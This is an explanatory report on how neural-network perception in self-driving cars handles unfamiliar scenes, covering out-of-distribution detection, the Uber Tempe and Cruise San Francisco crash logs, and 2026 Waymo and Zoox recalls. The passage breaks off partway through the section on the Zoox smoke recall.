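# How learned perception systems handle scenes their training did not prepare them for

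## What a novel scene is and how a machine reads a scene

A learned perception system is software that uses a neural network to turn readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, or directly into movement. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts its constants, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of recorded examples. Self-driving cars and many robots depend on such networks. The training examples cannot include every situation, so every such system eventually meets a novel scene, meaning one its training did not cover.

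In their overview of driving architectures, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) call the space of possible driving scenarios effectively unbounded. They expect networks trained on very large fleets to cope better with rare events because their training data includes more of them. That would make fewer scenes novel, but it leaves open how the networks would handle the scenes that are still novel.

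### One camera frame through a modular system

Suppose a car is following a van along a two-lane road, with a cyclist to the right and an armchair that has fallen off a lorry lying in the lane. The car's front camera captures the scene in one frame. The simulated cameras in *SDAC*, a synthetic dataset of road anomalies by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, have a resolution of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. At that resolution, with three colour values per pixel, the frame consists of about 6.3 million numbers.

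In the classical design, which engineers call modular, separate programs handle the frame in turn:

- **Sensing** gathers the camera image together with readings from other instruments, such as radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Companies disagree about how much is enough. The robotaxi operator Waymo argues in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone do not suffice, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras only.
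- **Detection and classification** draws a box around each object and attaches a label: van, cyclist.
- **Tracking** links each box to the boxes of earlier frames, which yields the object's speed and heading.
- **Prediction** forecasts where each tracked object will go over the next several seconds.
- **Planning** computes a path for the car, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

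The detection network computes layers of intermediate numbers between its input and its output, called its internal representation, features or an embedding. These numbers may reflect the armchair's texture, height and four short legs even if the network has no label for armchairs. The record passed to the next program contains much less information. In early systems, a programmer chose the fields of each record, such as the type of vehicle, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that one of the main weaknesses of the modular design is that the planner may work from abstractions that have already discarded part of what the sensors recorded.

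### One network from image to action

The alternative is to train a single end-to-end network that takes in the frame and puts out a steering command or a path. Training adjusts every layer to reduce the error in that final output. In the simplest versions, the intermediate results have no defined meaning. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites a network that maps an image, some vehicle measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action, and contrasts it with networks that also learn object detection or depth estimation as side tasks.

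Guan and colleagues warn that the term "end-to-end" now covers a wide range of systems. Many systems sold or published as end-to-end keep structured representations inside, such as a bird's-eye map of features or an occupancy map, which records whether each cell of space around the car is filled. Some, including NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo, are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built from a model pretrained on images and text and then trained to output actions. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how Alpamayo preprocesses its inputs, runs them through a 36-block language decoder that writes out a chain of reasoning in words, generates a sequence of actions, and converts that sequence into a path. Each decoder block has internal representations, and the written reasoning is another representation that people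 can read.

Waymo's design lies between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large components that exchange learned embeddings, along with explicit objects that a separate layer can check while the car drives. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said that pure end-to-end systems, which Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing, do not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. That is a competitor's judgement, and according to Understanding AI, both camps exaggerate the difference.

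The difference matters for novel scenes in one respect. A modular system reduces the armchair to a label and a box before the planner receives it, whereas a single network can carry features that have no label all the way to the action. But the single network must also output some path for every frame, and nothing in its construction guarantees that its path for an armchair is sensible.

### Why an unfamiliar thing gets a familiar label

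Most classifiers are closed-set models, which means they must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, which works on the implicit assumption that the world contains nothing else.

The last step of the computation enforces this. The network produces one raw score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores z₁ to z_N into probabilities:

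p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so some class always ranks highest. If the classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the armchair scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65. The probabilities are then 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the classifier passes the armchair to the rest of the system as a car. Subtracting 10 from all three scores, as if the object resembled none of the classes, leaves the probabilities unchanged because the common factor cancels. The probabilities therefore show how the classes compare with one another, but not how well any of them fits the object.

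*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes the same fault geometrically. The softmax layer divides the whole space of possible inputs among the known classes, including the enormous regions that contain no training examples, and the network makes overconfident errors in those regions. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting any input whose top probability is low helps somewhat but does not deal with "fooling" images, which the network confidently labels as things they do not show.

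Gong and colleagues illustrate the fault with a road scene. They trained a network to label every pixel, with no class for buses, and gave it a scene with a white bus lying overturned straight ahead. The network labelled the bus as building. This single illustrative picture doesn't show how often such errors happen, but the error matters because the network gave a background label to an object lying across the car's path. A wrong label need not lead to a collision, though. In a system with an occupancy map, lidar returns from the bus could still mark the cells ahead as occupied, whatever the classifier's output.

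### Three kinds of novelty

The armchair is a novel object if the training set contains none. A bicycle hanging by its front wheel from the arm of a traffic light would be a novel arrangement, because the training set contains many bicycles and traffic lights but never one hanging from the other. A familiar street presents novel conditions when volcanic ash has turned the road, kerb and lane markings the same grey.

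Published schemes classify novel scenes differently. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, divide "corner cases", the industry's term for rare and difficult situations, into semantic ones, where something new occupies part of the image, and covariate ones, where the whole image looks different but contains only known kinds of things. Unusual arrangements of known objects don't fit neatly into either category. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a known object in an odd place acts like an unknown object if the model is sensitive to location, and otherwise is not a corner case. Gong and colleagues put odd positions in the same "scene level" as rain and fog. Real scenes also mix these kinds of novelty. One part of the SDAC dataset, for example, includes an overturned vehicle and a person lying on the road, in clear weather,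 rain and fog.

A scene's novelty is separate from its danger. Training may thoroughly cover a dangerous event, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, while an unusual cloud may be novel but harmless.

### Out of which distribution?

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is improbable under the distribution the training data came from, or of a kind absent from that distribution. Whether a scene is OOD therefore depends on the training data. Schmidt and colleagues propose defining a corner case as an image and label whose joint probability under the training data is close to zero, so a case stops being a corner case as soon as engineers add examples of it to the training set. They point to a taxonomy that lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler automated systems they discuss operate only in traffic jams.

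Whether an object is novel depends on the network's task as much as on its training data. An armchair is novel to a network that names road users, but it may be hardly novel to one that only estimates the distance to the nearest surface, since the armchair is just another surface.

Even when the data and task are fixed, the boundary between familiar and novel scenes is a matter of choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A trained network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. The pictures do not clearly stop belonging to the original distribution at any step. Guérin and colleagues add that the network classifies some altered pictures correctly and some ordinary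 ones incorrectly, so novelty does not always match error. They would therefore judge an alarm by whether it catches errors, which is a strong approach when the aim is safety.

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, agree that "out-of-distribution" has no generally accepted precise definition, and they distinguish several kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when engineers train a drone's vision on daytime images and fly it at night. In a label shift, the answers change in frequency, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most detection research uses the term more narrowly to mean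 new classes of object, and only some of it covers changed conditions. A good result on unfamiliar objects is therefore poor evidence of how a system will handle changed conditions such as volcanic ash.

### Representing, flagging and responding

Research on novel scenes often fails to distinguish three abilities. A system represents the novelty if its internal representation differs from what an ordinary scene would produce in a way that another component could read. It flags the novelty if something turns that difference into an alarm. It responds well if the vehicle or robot then behaves safely.

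A network may not represent what is new in a scene. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) attributes a consistent class of missed anomalies to features so new that the pretrained network does not capture them well. When the network does represent the difference, a system usually flags it by computing a novelty score, a number meant to rise as inputs resemble the training data less, and raising an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The component that does this while the system runs is called a monitor.

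Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose some action, even while a monitor signals that its perception is unreliable. Designers therefore add a fallback, a safer behaviour such as slowing, stopping or asking a person for help. The fallback can create hazards of its own, as when a delivery drone responds to an alarm by landing on a busy road. A robot can also act safely without an alarm. A car may brake for the armchair simply because the cells ahead are full, even though no part of the system has registered anything odd.

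Waymo gives an example in which accurate geometry is not enough. A vehicle is on fire ahead, but the lane beside it is physically clear. A fast perception component could correctly detect the free space, so Waymo also uses a vision-language model that can contribute a signal to turn around or take another route. Waymo gives no figures for how often the model does this.

### Information a system holds and cannot use

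Unusable information is information that the system represents internally but that does not lead it to an appropriate action. This can happen because the system has no category for the thing represented, never learned a response to it, or has another goal that outweighs the response.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism by which a network loses evidence that an object belongs to none of its classes. To score a class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. Features that matter only for other classes get weights near zero, so they add almost nothing to the score, even when they would show that the object is unfamiliar. For one class of everyday photographs, the average raw score was 8.96 for genuine members and 8.14 for the unknown objects that the network most confidently mistook for members. A score that also compares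 the features before weighting with the class average separated the two groups better, with 0.65 for members and 0.37 for the unknown objects. These figures come from one class chosen as an illustration, but tests on five networks supported the wider idea. The networks classified photographs and were not driving systems.

A network is most likely to lack a response to a novel scene when it learns by imitating human drivers. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that the recordings contain few or no examples of rare situations, and that people handle these situations inconsistently. The network's features may represent the ash distinctly even though no training example links them to slowing down. Developers try to address this with simulated rare events and further training by reward.

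The remaining cause is how the system weighs rewards and costs. Suppose a planner assigns a cost of 5 to an emergency stop and 40 to a collision, and puts the chance that the shape ahead is solid at 10%. Driving on has an expected cost of 4, which is less than the cost of stopping, so the car drives on even though the system has registered a possible obstacle. End-to-end systems have no visible calculation like this, but the training goals that Nebot and Berrio Perez list include smoothness and fewer human interventions alongside safety margins, and the first two can similarly discourage caution.

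All of these failures look the same to a bystander, who sees only that the car does not slow down, but their remedies have little in common. A missing category calls for a new class or a component that uses the discarded features, a missing response calls for more training, and an outweighed response calls for weighing that response differently. After a crash such as the one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a dark road, investigators need the car's internal records to tell which failure occurred.

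### How researchers score a novelty detector

Three measures recur in the literature, and a small invented case shows how they differ. A detector gives novelty scores to ten frames, four of them novel:

| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | novel | novel | ordinary | novel | ordinary | ordinary | novel | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary |

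AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen novel frame scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The novel frame scores higher in 20 of the 24 possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Valdenegro-Toro calls it the most common measure.

Average precision is based on the share of frames that are novel, counting from the top of the list down to each novel frame. Here those shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, and average precision is their mean, which is also 0.83.

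The false-alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel ones. With only four novel frames, the detector has to catch all four, so the threshold drops to 0.30. At that threshold it also flags three of the six ordinary frames, so the FPR95 is 50%.

If ordinary frames become ten times as common with the same spread of scores, AUROC and FPR95 do not change, but average precision falls to 0.59 because there are now ten times as many false alarms for each true one. Novelty is far rarer than that on real roads, which is why a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful in a car. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces a false alarm every ten seconds on average. None of the three measures accounts for what the car does after an alarm.

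The evidence should therefore show what the system's internal representation contained when a novel scene arrived, and whether anything turned that into a warning, early enough to matter and without constant false alarms on ordinary roads. It should also show what the vehicle or robot did next and, where it held information that it failed to act on, whether a monitor, a fallback or a person could have used that information.

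## What crash investigations found inside the perception logs

Investigators have published a self-driving car's internal records for two crashes in enough detail to follow what its software registered from one fraction of a second to the next. The first crash, involving an Uber car, killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The second, involving a Cruise car, severely injured a woman in San Francisco in October 2023. Both companies changed their software afterwards, so the records describe outdated versions, but few other sources show at which step a system on a public road failed to use what its sensors had detected.

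### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph along North Mill Avenue, a wide, streetlit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place with no crosswalk. The car carried a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the data the car recorded:

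| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none | continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | stationary | continued |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | continued at 45 mph |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left | continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternated between vehicle and other | alternated between stationary and along the left lane | continued |
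| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | continued |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | continued |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | could no longer steer round it; withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

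The car slowed by a few miles per hour over this period, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The sensors detected the woman throughout, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The car reported no sensor or system failure on the trip.

### How a new label discarded the motion history

Uber's software predicted an object's path from an assigned goal and the object's tracking history. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. The tracking history consisted of the places where the sensors had already detected the object.

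When the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's tracking history and treated her as a new object with one known position. It could not calculate speed or direction from one position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the next reading had the same label, a little history built up again, but the software then used the goal to predict that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the car. When the label changed again, it stopped using that history too. Neither prediction put her in the car's path.

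NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical report behind the main one, explains that the software also assigned no goal to objects labeled "other", because it could not infer an object's destination without identifying the object. It treated such an object as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path.

Closed-set models must give every object a known label, and an obvious remedy is to add a class for unknown things. Uber's system had such a class, so it did not have to label the woman a car, but its prediction for that class was no more cautious than its predictions for the others.

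The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it detected them continuously and kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk and says the design did not account for jaywalking.

Whether this scene was novel is debatable. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, so jaywalking was common on the road even though the system's design did not account for it. The unstable labels would make sense if people pushing bicycles were rare in the classifier's training data, but the NTSB does not describe that data or establish that they were rare.

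### Braking that came too late

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed the woman squarely in the car's path. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking rate faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began.

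Uber said it added the delay because the system, still in development, sometimes detected hazards that did not exist and would otherwise have made violent manoeuvres for no reason. The delay also made the car slower to respond to real hazards, which is the same trade-off behind the false-alarm measures described earlier.

After the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if doing so within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, leaving any further action to the operator. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

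Without the suppression, the SUV would have reached the woman at about 19 mph instead of 39, according to a rough calculation. The logged speeds place the SUV about 73 feet from the point of impact when the suppression began. The calculation assumes a lag of 0.3 seconds, then braking at an average of 0.92 g, the rate police estimated the SUV could achieve on that road.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done even better, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results are optimistic.

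### Was the information missing in Tempe?

The car had most of what it needed to avoid the crash. By 3.9 seconds before impact, its sensors had been detecting the woman for 1.7 seconds, and the NTSB puts the car about 243 feet from the point of impact. It could have stopped in roughly 140 feet within Uber's own braking limits. A straight line through the woman's successive positions would have pointed towards the car's lane, but the prediction step discarded those positions.

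Uber changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether keeping the object's history would have been enough on its own to prevent the crash. The revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, allows for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and no longer suppresses emergency braking. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version and reported that it labelled the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

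That is a company's claim about a single scene, and its engineers already knew the outcome. The new software also got the label right, so the test cannot separate the benefit of better classification from that of better memory. Uber said that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the perception software, as the probable cause. The operator was distracted by a personal phone that was streaming a television show, and looked at the lower centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving and for most of the last six seconds before the crash. In a reconstruction under the same lighting, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet. The officer was looking for a person, so that distance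 overstates how far away an ordinary driver would notice one, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity.

The finding reflects the agency's view that a test vehicle's developing system will have limitations and that the risk depends on the safeguards around it. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the woman's own crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The operator was the fallback, but the first alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

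### San Francisco: a person under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them, with nobody aboard, pulled away from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped briefly, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

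Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired, examined the robotaxi's logs. Cruise (2024) released the analysis, with many passages blacked out, as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators.

The robotaxi's perception worked well at first. Its lidar detected the woman 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and the software labelled her a pedestrian and tracked her all the way across its lane. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. But the planner compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own path, and it had no step for working out what would happen if two other road users hit each other.

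After the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. A person tumbling over a car's roof is a new combination of familiar things. The robotaxi last labelled her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before reaching her. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact because it detected occupied space ahead. It did respond to an unlabelled obstacle, as it might to an armchair in the road, but too late to slow by more than half a mile per hour before contact.

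In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent reading of the two documents, automated-vehicle safety specialist Koopman (2024) calls this the "vanishing pedestrian". The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but just after a car hit them a few feet away, the software behaved as though they were no longer nearby.

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent writes in its summary that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan striking her. But it also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. The Nissan struck her about two seconds before that. The calculation better supports Koopman's view that the car could physically have stopped in time. Exponent has better support for its claim that a human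 driver with normal reaction times would probably have hit her too.

### How a safe manoeuvre did harm

The worst failure came after the impact. The robotaxi correctly detected the collision, but its software then had to work out where on the car the impact was to choose its response. A severe frontal collision called for an emergency stop, while a milder one called for pulling over into the outermost lane. Cruise had designed the pullover to bring the car to a stable stop away from moving traffic, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition.

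To locate the impact, the software looked up the most recent tracking information for nearby objects. By then the front of the car hid most of the woman's body from the lidar sensors used for tracking, and only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The resulting track did not match her position, and the software classified the collision as a side impact and selected the pullover.

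A map error was another reason the robotaxi did not stay where it was. It was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. The car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second before it moved off, reaching 7.7 mph.

Three sources of information could have shown that something was wrong during those 20 feet:

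- **The left-side camera** had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.
- **The wheels** met resistance from her body. This set off the traction control about 3.8 seconds after impact.
- **The wheel-speed sensors** recorded a growing mismatch between the left rear wheel and the others. At 5.8 seconds the mismatch put the car into a degraded state, its response to a suspected malfunction, and the car came to rest three seconds later.

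The wheel-speed mismatch finally stopped the car. As The Autopian pointed out, the trapped person caused this technical fault, but the system never identified a person there. Koopman notes that the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A general check on whether the car was moving as commanded therefore stopped it when the perception system had not, although the check was designed for hardware faults and took several seconds to act.

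### What other processing could have done in San Francisco

The lidar could not reach most of the woman's body, so even a better classifier could not have recovered the missing information from its readings. The camera images did contain her legs, and the software briefly detected them, but the detection had no effect.

After a collision, Cruise's software cautiously treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so the missing pedestrian label did not affect the choice of manoeuvre. Exponent therefore ruled out the unstable labels as a contributing factor in the movement after the crash and blamed the wrong position estimate. In Tempe, however, the changing label led to the wrong path prediction.

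Koopman argues that the car should have stayed still until someone at Cruise's remote assistance centre had approved any movement, because the software had recorded a collision with something it was treating as a person and had recently lost track of a pedestrian. This was the simplest alternative, and it would not have required better perception. The centre connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, and one staff member recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps. But the car was already pulling over by the time the centre connected, so staff who could have understood the scene had no chance to prevent the manoeuvre.

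A car that stops and waits after every knock will block traffic. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for robotaxis stranded in the street, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. Pulling over was a reasonable fallback for a scratched door. It became dangerous because the car chose it using the same tracking that the unusual scene had disrupted, so the fallback offered little protection when that tracking failed.

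Cruise later changed the software and filed a recall. According to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the recall covered cars that might pull over after a collision when they should remain stationary. Exponent said an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without looking.

### What the logs can establish

Investigations like these are the best available evidence of how perception systems fail. In video from the forward camera of the car in the Tempe crash, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but the log shows that radar had detected her more than three seconds earlier. Without the log, someone watching the video might reasonably conclude that the car's sensors had missed a dark figure at night.

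The logs record what one program passed to another, such as labels, positions and predicted paths. Neither published account describes the numbers inside the neural networks, so the evidence of unusable information in these cases concerns only the system as a whole. Uber's network may have formed features that distinguished a woman with a bicycle from a car but went unused, or it may never have formed them.

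The NTSB's account also deserves more trust than Exponent's. Uber supplied the Tempe data, but the NTSB is a federal agency with no stake in the product, and it checked the car's recorded motion against Volvo's separate recorders. It had no second source for the labels. Exponent was working for Cruise, relied on the company's data and documents, and said it could not guarantee their accuracy. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants and its report as heavily redacted. The redactions remove most of the detail on how the software tracked the woman between the two impacts. Koopman advises readers to assume that both Cruise documents present the company as favourably as possible. This makes the admissions that hurt Cruise, such as the briefly detected legs, more credible than the finding that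 the first impact might have been unavoidable.

Investigations of this kind cannot establish how often such failures happen. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode at all its test sites over about 18 months, and no test car hit a pedestrian in any of them. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. These figures give some idea of how rare the injuries were, but the underlying fault may have been more common. Uber's software may have dropped a pedestrian's history many times a day without harm, because the person stopped at the kerb or the operator braked.

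Investigators read logs this closely only after someone has been hurt, as in the more recent NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. To measure how often a label change erases a person's path, someone would have to examine the logs of ordinary trips just as closely.

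## What recalls and fleet records show about unfamiliar road scenes

Recall filings include events in which nobody got hurt, so they cover a wider range of failures than crash investigations. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, and the robotaxi operators Waymo and Zoox have filed several such reports about scenes their cars handled badly.

Robotaxi recalls usually concern the driving software, which the operator updates itself on cars it owns. The number of recalled vehicles is the number that ran the affected software, so it is a poor guide to how often the fault occurred. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars over flooding, for example, but its filing describes a single event involving one car.

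The companies write these reports themselves, usually in a few paragraphs. The reports describe what the car did and sometimes whether it had detected the hazard, which is enough to sort the cases roughly by what failed.

### Hazards the cars detected but handled badly

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The company says the defect is limited to higher-speed roads, where its cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane.

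This is an unusually clear case of a car that had the right information but did not act on it properly. The software could recognise the hazard and had a response to it, but the response was too weak. Perhaps another goal outweighed stopping. A car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind, so a planner might reasonably require more certainty about the water there than on a quiet street. This is an inference, because Waymo does not give the depth of the water, the distance at which the car detected it or how confident the software was. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the software misjudged the flood or assessed it correctly and the car continued anyway.

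An earlier Waymo software recall, in February 2024, followed two collisions with the same pickup truck. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, when a Waymo car hit it. A second Waymo car hit it a few minutes later. Waymo explained that the mismatch between the directions of the two trucks had led its cars to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. Both trucks were familiar objects, and the cars' sensors had no trouble with them. The failure came at the prediction step, as in the Tempe crash. The second collision also shows how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers, because both cars ran the same software and so made the same mistake.

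### Freeway work zones that the cars missed or ranked too low

Waymo's problems with freeway construction continued from April to November 2026, through two software updates. The company describes the first part in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) report what the later filing, 26E086, adds.

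| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | – | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,871 cars |
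| 16 to 29 June | – | Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents | Waymo issued another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |
| 19 November | – | Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 cars, without a final remedy |

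Waymo says that in the spring events the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second could happen if, for example, a car moved away from a slow lorry and treated a gap between two cones as free road. That would be another case in which the car had the information but gave more weight to another goal.

The filing joins the two causes with "and/or", so it does not show how many of the seven Bay Area cars recognised the closure. Any that did would need different priorities rather than more training examples. For the Phoenix events, Waymo gives only one cause, the failure to recognise the signs.

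The June update addressed both causes. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This is a sensible fallback because it reduces the harm from a mistake the car has already made, but it still depends on the car detecting the zone.

The update did not end the problem, and the published numbers are not enough to tell whether it reduced the rate. The recall filings describe 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo also mentions "other events" in the spring without counting them. The two periods are hard to compare because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and its driverless fleet grew between the two. Nobody has published how many miles the cars drove on freeways in either period or how many closures they passed correctly.

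Wilkins quotes a description of the autumn fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again combines a failure to recognise with a failure to respond. Waymo attributes the fault to unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), but has not publicly given enough detail to show what was unusual about them. Waymo's training data presumably contains many traffic cones, so the layout of the cones, the speed or the lighting may have been unfamiliar instead. It is also possible that the scenes were not novel.

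California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), in a statement in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The department said the incidents had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May.

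The department cited two recent incidents. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 5 November, but KQED's 17 November report places it in the previous week, which fits the three entries that the recall filing dates to 9 November. In the other, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

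Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets too. Potter writes that before Waymo can return to California's freeways, the department wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not set a date for a decision.

### Smoke, chains and people close to the car

In other filings, the car did not detect some or all of the hazard. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which firefighters had not yet marked off with cones. It drove in, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke".

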